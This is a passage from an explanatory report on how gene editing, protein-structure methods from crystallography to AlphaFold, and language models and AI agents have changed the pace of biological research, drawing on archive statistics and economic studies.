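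KJ had three infusions between February and April 2025. CHOP (2026) reported that a year after the first, he was walking and talking, could eat more protein and needed less medicine, but his doctors did not call the treatment a cure. The review *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* points out that one patient cannot show how well the treatment would work in others.

The doctors could move quickly because they reused most of the parts. Nanoparticles can carry many different editors to the liver, and the patient-specific guide is short and cheap to change. CRISPR's low cost per target, which had helped it spread through laboratories, also shortened the design of this medicine. The work drew on years of preclinical research, so the lag for the whole treatment was longer than six months.

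Ordinary trials would cancel much of this gain, because diseases like KJ's have too few patients for them. In February 2026 the FDA announced a "plausible mechanism" framework that treats all versions of an editor as one drug. A single trial could enrol patients with any of seven related liver disorders, and good results in as few as 5 to 10 patients might be enough for approval. A trial that small is quick but provides little evidence about rare harms. A ten-patient trial would have a 60% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 20.

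In March 2026, KJ's doctors were still hoping for permission to start such a trial, according to the patient group NUCDF (2026). In October, the FDA added a non-binding draft on approving individualised editing products (*Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, 2026). In *Personalized CRISPR therapies could soon reach thousands*, Urnov and Kassim (2026) also want similar treatments tested together, and argue that developers will have to share data and change how they make medicines.

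Newer gene editors still take years to reach patients. Researchers first described prime editing in 2019. It can replace short stretches of DNA without cutting both strands. Delange (2026) reports in *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease* that the first patient in a trial for the disease, in which copper builds up in the liver and brain, received the therapy in October 2026.

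## Protein structures: X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold

Biologists have used three tools in turn to find the shapes of proteins. X-ray crystallography took 46 years to yield its first protein structure. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) produced only blurry images for about three decades, then spread quickly once better detectors arrived. Within a year of AlphaFold's release in July 2021, its makers had published predicted shapes for almost every known protein, but laboratories kept determining structures by experiment much as before.

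The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of experimentally determined structures, makes it possible to compare all three tools. Since the 1990s biologists have had to deposit a structure there before they can publish a paper on it. The PDB opened in 1971 with 7 structures and passed 250,000 in February 2026, according to RCSB PDB (2026), the American partner in the group that runs the archive. These numbers don't include AlphaFold's predictions, which are in a separate database.

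The table gives the number of structures released each year, from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. The total for 2025 comes from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

| Year | X-ray crystallography | Cryo-EM | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1990 | 135 | 0 | 142 |
| 2000 | 2,236 | 14 | 2,624 |
| 2012 | 8,141 | 67 | 8,751 |
| 2016 | 9,921 | 412 | 10,805 |
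| 2021 | 9,237 | 2,951 | 12,586 |
| 2025 | 10,083 | 7,240 | 17,589 |

### From table salt to pepsin

Neighbouring atoms in a protein are about 0.15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart. A light microscope can't separate details much closer than 200 nanometres. X-rays have a short enough wavelength, but no lens focuses them well enough to form an image of a molecule, so crystallographers record how the atoms scatter the X-rays and calculate the image from that. A single molecule scatters too little to measure, but a crystal contains a huge number of copies in the same orientation. Their scattered waves reinforce each other in certain directions and produce a pattern of spots on a detector.

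Max von Laue and two colleagues in Munich recorded the first such pattern in 1912. The British physicist Lawrence Bragg worked out how the spots depend on the spacing of the atoms, and in 1913 he published the arrangement of atoms in table salt. The first major finding therefore came about a year after the first pattern.

Proteins took much longer, partly because nobody could get a good diffraction pattern from one. Protein crystals are full of water and lose their order when they dry out. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot, later Dorothy Hodgkin, X-rayed a crystal of the digestive enzyme pepsin while it was still wet. The crystal gave sharp spots, which meant that every pepsin molecule had the same definite shape, but Bernal and Crowfoot couldn't calculate that shape from the spots.

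### The phase problem

Each spot comes from one scattered wave. To calculate the image, crystallographers need each wave's amplitude, or strength, and its phase, the position of its peaks relative to those of the other waves. The spot's brightness gives the amplitude but not the phase, because X-rays oscillate about two billion billion times a second, too fast for any detector to follow.

In one dimension, the density of electrons at position x is a sum of waves:

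ρ(x) = A₁ cos(2πx − φ₁) + A₂ cos(4πx − φ₂) + …

Here x runs from 0 to 1 across the unit that the crystal repeats, the A's are amplitudes and the φ's are phases. Suppose there are only two waves, each with amplitude 1, and φ₁ is 0. If φ₂ is also 0, the waves reinforce at x = 0 and make one tall peak, which looks like a single atom. If φ₂ is 180°, they make two lower peaks at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, which look like two atoms. Both crystals would give the same spots.

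Bragg could work out the structure of salt by trying a few simple arrangements of atoms and checking which one matched the X-ray spots. A protein has thousands of atoms and produces thousands of spots, so trial and error would not work.

Max Perutz, who had worked on haemoglobin in Cambridge since 1937, found a way round this in 1953. He attached mercury atoms to the haemoglobin molecules without disturbing the crystal. A mercury atom has 80 electrons, compared with 6 for carbon, so it visibly changes the brightness of many spots. From those changes crystallographers can find where the mercury sits and calculate the wave that it scatters. Waves add like arrows laid end to end, so the amplitude of the protein's wave (P), the mercury's wave (H) and the combined wave (C) form a triangle. Its angles give the missing phase:

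cos(φ_P − φ_H) = (C² − P² − H²) / (2 × P × H)

If P is 100, H is 30 and C is 115, the cosine is 0.39, and the protein's phase differs from the mercury's by 67°. The formula doesn't determine whether the protein's wave is ahead or behind. Crystallographers find out which by using another crystal with a heavy atom in a different place.

John Kendrew, Perutz's colleague, applied the method to myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, and published the first protein structure in 1958. It showed details of 0.6 nanometres, enough to follow the folded chain but not to see atoms. That map required about 400 diffraction spots. The number of spots needed grows with the cube of the sharpness, so his map at 0.2 nanometres, two years later, required almost 10,000. His group did the calculations on EDSAC, an early electronic computer at Cambridge, and could hardly have done them by hand.

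Kendrew's protein structure came 46 years after Laue's discovery of X-ray diffraction. The first 22 years passed before anyone took an X-ray photograph of a wet protein crystal, and another 19 before Perutz determined the phases of one. The structure followed five years later.

### Ten thousand crystal structures a year

The field's output stayed small for decades after that. The archive released 16 X-ray structures in 1980 and 135 in 1990. In 2000 it released 2,236, nearly 17 times as many as in 1990. Some of the increase in the early 1990s may reflect the new rule about depositing structures before publication, but the rule can't explain why growth continued for so long.

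Several complementary inventions arrived within about 20 years of each other. Kendrew had chosen a protein he could extract in bulk from whale meat, but from the 1980s biologists could put a gene into bacteria and have them make almost any protein. Synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped particle accelerators, supplied far brighter X-rays than laboratory tubes, so crystals could be smaller and exposures shorter. Freezing the crystals protected them from the beam.

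Synchrotrons also made the phase problem easier to solve, because users can choose the X-ray wavelength. Bacteria fed selenium will build it into a protein in place of sulphur. Near a particular wavelength, selenium atoms absorb X-rays strongly, which changes the wave they scatter. Wayne Hendrickson, an American crystallographer, measured the same crystal at several wavelengths and worked out the phases from the differences, so he no longer needed a set of crystals with different heavy atoms.

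Computers provided the most common shortcut, molecular replacement. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that almost 90% of recent X-ray structures relied on it. A program places the known structure of a similar protein in a model of the crystal, calculates the phases it would produce and combines them with the measured amplitudes. The result is a rough map, which the crystallographer then corrects. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their amino acids, the small molecules that link up to form a protein chain. Each solved structure therefore makes the structures of related proteins easier to solve, but the method does not work for proteins without known relatives.

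The yearly number of X-ray structures levelled off at about 10,000 around 2016. Even with better beams and software, the method still needed crystals, and many proteins don't form good ones, including many membrane proteins and many large, flexible assemblies. By then crystallographers could also use cryo-electron microscopy.

### Blurred pictures until 2013

Electrons can replace X-rays. In a modern electron microscope, their wavelength is about 0.002 nanometres. Magnets focus the electrons to form an image directly, avoiding the phase problem that held up Perutz. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in 1931.

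But a strong electron beam destroys proteins, and the vacuum inside the microscope dries them out. Jacques Dubochet and colleagues in Heidelberg solved the drying problem in the early 1980s by plunging a thin film of water into liquid ethane, which cooled it so fast that ice crystals had no time to form. The water became a glass that held the proteins in their natural shape, and by 1984 the group had published images of viruses preserved this way.

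Microscopists use a weak electron beam to avoid damaging the protein, so each picture is mostly noise. Joachim Frank in New York state developed programs that sort pictures of many copies of a protein by viewing direction, then average those that match. Averaging 10,000 pictures cuts the noise 100-fold, because noise falls with the square root of the number of pictures. The programs then combine the averages from all directions into a three-dimensional map. Most maps were still too coarse to show atoms, and crystallographers jokingly called the field "blobology". Richard Henderson in Cambridge reached atomic detail in 1990, but only for a protein that forms flat, regular sheets.

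The camera was the main limitation of cryo-electron microscopy. Digital cameras converted the electrons to light before recording them, which blurred the picture, and photographic film was slow to process. The beam also moved the proteins during the exposure. Around 2012, laboratories became able to buy detectors that record electrons directly. These produce sharper images and take many frames a second, so a program can correct for the movement. Better software for sorting the pictures came out at about the same time. In December 2013, Yifan Cheng, David Julius and colleagues in San Francisco published the structure of TRPV1, a membrane protein that nerves use to sense heat and chilli, at a resolution of 0.34 nanometres without using crystals.

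The PDB released 67 cryo-EM structures in 2012, 119 in 2013, 412 in 2016, 2,386 in 2020 and 7,240 in 2025, doubling about every two years on average (RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*). A separate archive for cryo-EM maps took 17 years to collect its first 10,000 entries and added another 10,000 in 2025 (wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026)). In the first quarter of 2026, cryo-EM accounted for 54.5% of new PDB deposits and crystallography for 44.5% (RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026)).

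The breakthrough in cryo-EM came about 29 years after the first images of viruses in glassy water, and the method took another 12 years to account for half of all new structures. Cryo-EM spread quickly in those 12 years, but much more slowly than CRISPR, probably in part because a cryo-EM laboratory needs a microscope that costs millions of dollars.

Cryo-EM also raised the output of the whole field. The number of structures released each year doubled between 2012 and 2025, and cryo-EM accounted for about four fifths of the increase. Crystallographers would otherwise have solved some of those structures, so the gain from cryo-EM is probably smaller than that.

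### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Three DNA bases code for each amino acid, so cheap DNA sequencing has given biologists the amino acid order of hundreds of millions of proteins. But finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021 the archive held structures for about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those known.

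In principle, the order of a protein's amino acids determines its shape, because the chain folds by itself. But a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ conceivable shapes, so checking them all at 10 trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers give out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures have been determined but not published, and compare the predictions with the real structures. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 nanometres of their true positions. The judges treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that the winners' averages rarely passed 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly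 90 in November 2020, which surprised most people in the field.

AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of a protein and looks up related sequences from other species. Where two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. If one becomes bulkier, for example, its neighbour may become smaller. Pairs that change together are likely to be close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. A neural network trained on the structures in the PDB uses these clues to predict the position of every atom, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Like the weather model GraphCast, AlphaFold learned from data built up over decades with an older method.

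It does not need a known relative of the protein. That is the advantage over molecular replacement on its own.

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. It added about 560,000 more in December, and in July 2022 it expanded the collection to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein whose sequence was then known.

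A comparison with about 100 experimental structures, cited by Hill and Stein, found that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict one default shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind a drug, a metal or another protein, and biologists often need the bound shape.

Findings still came quickly. In June 2022, eleven months after the release, researchers combined AlphaFold's predictions with cryo-EM to map most of the scaffold of the human nuclear pore, the large channel through which material enters and leaves the cell's nucleus. Andrea Pauli, a biochemist in Vienna, was studying how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. Using AlphaFold, her team identified Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. They proposed that it forms a complex with two other sperm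 proteins, confirmed this in the laboratory and published the result in 2024.

### Experiments after the release

The number of new experimental structures should have fallen after July 2021 if AlphaFold could replace experiments, or jumped if it made them much faster. Hill and Stein looked for either change in the 61,638 protein structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and March 2024. A laboratory sometimes deposits hundreds of near-identical structures on one day, perhaps the same protein with many different drugs, so Hill and Stein counted each batch once. They also left out proteins of the Covid-19 virus.

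After AlphaFold's release, researchers deposited experimental structures at about the same pace as before, perhaps slightly faster. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals kept publishing structure papers at a similar rate. Experimenters as a group didn't shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. However, a 2026 paper by another economist, Qian, which Hill and Stein cite, did find such a shift when comparing proteins within narrow classes.

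The raw totals look less flat. wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025) lists 14,573 structures deposited in 2021, 19,322 in 2024 and 20,974 in 2025. These figures include the batches that Hill and Stein removed and run almost two years past the end of their sample. But most of the growth came from cryo-EM, which was already growing fast. Its yearly releases rose fivefold from 2017 to 2021 and 2.5-fold from 2021 to 2025. There is no sign of a jump dating from AlphaFold.

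AlphaFold did change how crystallographers work. A predicted structure can serve as the starting model in molecular replacement, so AlphaFold often solves the phase problem for proteins that have no known relative. Before its release, crystallographers used molecular replacement for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no similarity to any other in the archive. That share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, the records for more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close relative listed an AlphaFold prediction as the starting model, compared with about 10% of the others.

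Researchers thus adopted the tool quickly for getting the phases, the step where it helps. That step comes after the slow work of making and purifying the protein, growing crystals and taking them to a synchrotron. The tool doesn't change those steps, so by the overall speedup formula they limit the total gain. A median of 11 months then passes between collecting the data and depositing the structure, and getting the phases is only one of the tasks in that period.

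Hill and Stein also mention that output may have held steady because structural biologists, many of them with permanent jobs, prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Leading journals still publish the results, which counts against this explanation, although the journals' editors and reviewers trained in the same field and may share that preference.

### Research on proteins that had no structure

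Most biologists who use protein structures never determine one. To see how AlphaFold's predictions affected these biologists' research, Hill and Stein used Swiss-Prot, a database in which specialists link each protein to the important papers about it. They compared two groups among its roughly 547,000 proteins with AlphaFold predictions. About 8% of Swiss-Prot proteins already had an experimental structure in July 2021, so a prediction added little new information about them. The rest had no experimental structure. If the predictions helped, research on the second group should have grown faster than research on the first, but only after the release.

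Papers on proteins with and without a prior structure grew at similar rates from 2017 to 2020. Afterwards, papers on proteins without one rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. The comparison leaves out papers that report structures, so it measures other biological research, such as work on what a protein does in the cell. Papers on protein function rose first. Papers on links to disease, interactions and where genes are active followed from about 2023, with relative gains of 60 to 100% by 2024. Papers on proteins without a prior structure were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold.

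The result is fairly convincing, because few other events in 2021 would have favoured specifically the proteins without structures. The gain depends somewhat on definitions, and drops to between 7 and 17% if a protein counts as solved when a relative with 30% similarity has a structure. A second test compared very short proteins on either side of AlphaFold's lower limit of 15 amino acids. It found a much larger effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that Hill and Stein put little weight on its size.

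A relative gain can also occur without any increase in total research. Proteins with a prior structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, but there were far fewer of them, so the two groups accounted for roughly equal shares of the literature. If each group had 100 papers a year and researchers shifted nine from one to the other, the groups would have 91 and 109, a relative rise of about 20% without any extra papers. Hill and Stein describe their finding as a shift in the direction of research, and the data don't show whether the total grew.

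Cheap sequencing had largely failed to draw biologists away from the same few proteins, so even a modest shift is notable.

### More structures per user

In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reached a more positive result on experiments. They followed individual scientists, counting each as a user from the first paper that cited AlphaFold 2 or built on work that did. They matched users with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations, and compared how each group's output changed.

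Users submitted 45.3% more structures to the PDB than the comparison group. They determined structures for 44.6% more distinct proteins, and for 48.8% more proteins that had no previous structure. Whole laboratories submitted 26.8% more structures. But users published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more. Most scientists hold back their structures until a paper appears, so the simplest explanation is that users put more structures into each paper. The steps after the structure, such as testing what the protein does and writing it up, may have taken as long as before.

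AlphaFold users can gain 45% while the field's total barely changes, partly because they determine only some of its structures. Suppose 200 users determine 400 structures a year and 800 other researchers determine 800. If AlphaFold raised the users' output by 45% and changed nothing else, they would determine 580, and the total would rise by 15%, from 1,200 to 1,380. A gain of that size, spread over three years, would be hard to distinguish from the growth already under way.

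The same relative gain is possible with no increase in the total number of structures. If users went from 400 structures to 504 and non-users fell from 800 to 696, the total would stay at 1,200, but users would still have done 45% better by comparison. That could happen if grants, microscope time or the most promising projects moved from non-users to users. Scientists might also have solved more structures by doing less of their other work.

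Another problem is selection, because scientists with a large grant, a new cryo-EM machine or several nearly finished structures have more reason to use AlphaFold than those winding down a laboratory. Timing makes this worse. Scientists often cite AlphaFold in the papers that report new structures, so they count as users just as their output peaks. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reply that people who took up other leading methods in structural biology showed small gains or none, though general ambition should have helped them too. This is a good answer to the idea that users are simply better scientists, but it works less well against timing, since a method used to determine structures will attract people who are about to determine some. They also say that they can't claim to have isolated a causal effect.

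Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, supported the Innovation Growth Lab study. The lab states that it kept control of the methods and conclusions, and it published its code. Hill and Stein name no funder. The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because one compares AlphaFold users with other researchers and the other measures the whole field. The field's total is better evidence of whether AlphaFold has raised the field's output.

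### Harder targets

A count of structures gives the first structure of a protein the same weight as the fiftieth. AlphaFold might therefore have increased the share of new proteins without changing the total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tested this on 245,396 structures in the PDB. They named no funder either.

They took citations as a sign of use. Papers that cite AlphaFold 2 accounted for 38.7% of the cryo-EM structures and 20.2% of the crystallography structures deposited in 2024. Their figure for all structures, 20.5%, looks too low, since the two rates together imply about 27%. Use grew quickly at first and then more slowly, following the same S-shaped curve as many earlier technologies. A curve fitted only to data up to late 2022 predicted the later levelling off.

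Sun and colleagues then grouped proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release the fall stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change appeared only among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, whereas a general post-pandemic effect should have appeared among the badly predicted ones as well. Papers that cite AlphaFold also studied 38.3% more novel proteins than papers that don't.

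Structures from AlphaFold users fit their data slightly worse than other structures did. The difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures whose original data were equally sharp. AlphaFold users had chosen proteins that give poor data, and that choice would have looked like a failure in an ordinary count of output or quality.

The archive's own totals show less of a change. In RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, new distinct sequences at the same 70% level came to about 30 for every 100 structures released in each year from 2017 to 2024, with no visible break in 2021. Sun and colleagues gave each project equal weight, however many structures it produced, which is a better way to measure what scientists choose to study. Still, an effect that is visible only after careful weighting is modest, and what they found is a halt in a decline, without a rise so far.

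The same shift appeared in papers by biologists who use structures. In 2025, the share of these papers that dealt with genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. This result agrees with Hill and Stein's, although the two teams used different databases and methods.

Sun and colleagues explain this by where each tool helps most. Molecular replacement with experimental models worked best for proteins similar to ones already solved, which gave researchers a reason to keep studying similar proteins. AlphaFold helps most with proteins that have little earlier structural work to draw on.

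### Four years and no drugs yet

Hill and Stein have so far found no effect on early drug discovery. They used ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether a small molecule binds to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. After July 2021, the number of these tests on proteins without a prior structure did not rise relative to the number on proteins that already had one. The estimate is noisy because chemists have tested molecules against only about 1% of Swiss-Prot proteins and companies keep much of this work private, so a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

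Hill and Stein think chemists probably need more than a protein's shape to start work on a drug. Before a company pays for chemistry, it wants evidence that blocking the protein would help patients, and for most of the newly predicted proteins nobody has that evidence yet. Hill and Stein doubt that crystallographers have already solved the proteins that matter for medicine, which would also make the new predictions of little use to chemists. An American government programme estimates that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

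Hill and Stein acknowledge that it may be too early to judge, since their data on binding tests end in 2024, little more than three years after the release. Saquinavir, the first drug to block the HIV protease, reached patients in 1995, six years after crystallographers published the enzyme's structure. That was exceptionally fast, because regulators had sped up their reviews in response to AIDS and biologists already knew that the virus couldn't reproduce without the enzyme. Most drugs take much longer, including those that began with a genetic finding.

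So the absence of approved drugs is not evidence against AlphaFold. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the flat number of binding tests, which a laboratory can start within months of choosing a target. It holds for now because papers linking these proteins to disease began to multiply only around 2023, and chemists would have to read them before starting tests. If the number of tests is still flat around 2030, lack of time will no longer explain it well. A rise would not show that drugs had become cheaper to develop, because the falling returns behind Eroom's law come largely from drugs that fail in patients.

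Companies are working on the parts of drug design that AlphaFold 2 left out. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that designs medicines with AI, announced in February 2026 that its latest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 (2024) on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins (Isomorphic Labs). In November the company raised $5 billion and reported good results from laboratory work on cancer and immune diseases, but its first drugs had not yet entered clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs (2026)). If one entered trials in 2027 and spent the usual eight years in them, it would reach patients in about 2035, 14 years after AlphaFold 2's release.

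## Language models and AI agents in laboratory science

AlphaFold speeds up one step of a biologist's work. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can help with almost anything a scientist does at a desk, including reading papers, writing code and drafting manuscripts. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such program to reach a mass audience, in November 2022.

Scientists widely adopted these tools within months. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million papers, found that generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) spread through science faster than earlier kinds of AI, and more evenly between fields. Teams that used it were also smaller. Older AI methods usually required a computer scientist on the team, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot. It is much harder to tell whether the tools help laboratories discover more.

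### Seven hours a week

The broadest evidence comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study combined about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini models, citation records for more than 2,600 specialised models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The exchanges and citations show that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field.

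Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

Suppose AI lets a scientist finish a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours. If the saved hours go into more work of the same kind, output rises by a factor of 40/33, or about 1.2. On these assumptions, that is the most the saving could add, and it shrinks if the scientist has to check the AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. It isn't clear whether the seven hours saved already allow for this. If they don't, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking keeps 5.25 hours, and the factor falls to 1.15.

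Even the lower figure measures time, not output. It depends on scientists guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and studies of software developers show that such guesses can be badly wrong. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen users of AI, and most of the study's authors work for a company that sells AI. Laboratory work is also often limited by something other than desk time, such as the three weeks that some cells need to grow.

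The estimate could be too low because it counts only the work that scientists would have done anyway. A biologist who can now analyse a large dataset without hiring a programmer may take on a project they could not have done before.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined how good the untested hypotheses were.

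A growing backlog of ideas can still be useful if scientists can rank it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one idea in ten is right. AI then doubles its supply to 20 ideas a month without changing their average quality. If the laboratory picks ten at random, it still makes one discovery a month and adds ten ideas to its backlog. If it can score the ideas, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' real merit, it makes about 1.4 discoveries a month by testing the top ten. As in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening, the value of extra candidates depends on the quality of the test that sorts them.

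Codreanu expects AI to help with the sorting too. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so they may be using it to pick ideas that are likely to work rather than ones that would matter more.

### Counting papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, the team had an early OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. When a later abstract resembled the rewritten ones, the team counted its authors as AI users from that month on. The team then compared them with similar scientists whose abstracts showed no sign of AI.

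After adopting AI, scientists posted 52.9% more papers than the comparison group in the main archive for biology, 36.2% more in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, and 59.8% more in the one for social science. Depending on the archive, the gain was 43 to 89% for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that the models mainly saved time on writing in English, which does not speed up experiments.

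The papers also became harder to judge. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference when they showed no signs of AI, but less likely when they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors could once treat careful prose as a rough sign of careful work. Without that sign, they have to do more checking to find out whether a result is correct.

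Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase in papers. The detector has more chances to spot AI in the work of someone who posts more papers, so the method tends to select productive people. It also dates adoption from a new paper, as the study of AlphaFold users did, so it may catch people at a busy time.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, trained a language model to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts and ran it on 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

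To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely equal batches of papers spread out. AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than the others. Scientists who built on an AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less. The amount of available data explained which topics attracted AI, while popularity and funding did not. James Evans, a coauthor of the study, and his colleagues want AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, according to Physics World.

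The 4.63% narrowing is small, and most of the papers used older techniques, such as programs that classify images. The study's evidence on chatbots is preliminary.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared papers that used AI with a random sample of papers that didn't, more than a million in all, and scored each on novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, a score combining the two. Papers that applied existing AI programs stood out for unusual combinations of earlier work, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new terms.

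Both studies can be right, because each paper can combine earlier work in an unusual way while the papers as a group crowd into subjects with plenty of data. But Ding and colleagues' measures include citations over ten years, which can be complete only for papers published by about 2015. Their results therefore provide little evidence about language models.

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, estimated that a paper using neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused. The chance was 7 to 8% with one of the two and 16% with both. Supercomputers may complement AI, but strong laboratories are also more likely to have access to both, which could explain some of the difference.

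All these studies infer the use of AI from what authors wrote, so they can count non-users as users and miss users who leave no trace. If the program that Hao and colleagues used had wrongly marked one non-AI paper in 1,000, it would have produced about 41,000 false cases, 13% of all those it marked. Missed users make the measured gain too small. Suppose AI raises output by 40%, and a third of the supposed non-users are using it without leaving traces. The average output of the supposed non-users is then 13% higher than it would be without AI, and the measured gain drops from 40% to about 24%. This problem gets worse as AI spreads, because if nearly half of scientists use it daily, it is hard to find a comparison group that doesn't.

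### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to provide much better evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It was about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool had discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. *Nature* covered the paper, and economists discussed it widely. It appeared to trace the effects of AI from the laboratory to the product, which no study of publication records can do.

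In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had reported their concerns to the university. They warned that the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. The paper's figures are not evidence, and any forecast that relied on them needs another basis. The case also shows how little good evidence there was, since one unpublished student paper could carry so much weight.

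### Twenty-one hours to find an enzyme

AI agents could change laboratory science more than chatbots have. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) presents the first result from the company's own biology laboratory. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They were looking for undescribed families of proteins. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, one agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA "by eye", and these led to the new enzymes. CRISPR also appears in bacterial DNA as regular repeats.

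The search was fast because other people had spent decades filling the databases and sequencing had become cheap. But in early October 2026 nobody knew what the enzymes did, and the history of CRISPR suggests how long it can take to find out and put the answer to use. Japanese researchers found the CRISPR repeats in 1987, biologists showed in 2007 that they protect bacteria against viruses, and a test-tube experiment made Cas9 a gene-editing tool in 2012. The new enzymes should take less time to understand, because biologists now know what a system like this might do and have the tools to test it, but they could turn out to do nothing useful.

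There is also a dispute about who found them first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the result was essentially the same as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't read those conversations.

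Whoever is right, the discovery does not yet count as a first major finding for AI agents. Nobody can judge the enzymes' importance until their function is known, and the Copenhagen team had apparently made the same discovery without a search by 950 agents.

### Proteins that bind

OpenAI's result went further because a laboratory tested the model's designs. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which the company published in November 2026, describes how GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five medically interesting target proteins. For one target, the model proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow this. Specialised programs then supplied the final amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made the proteins and measured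 whether they attached to their targets.

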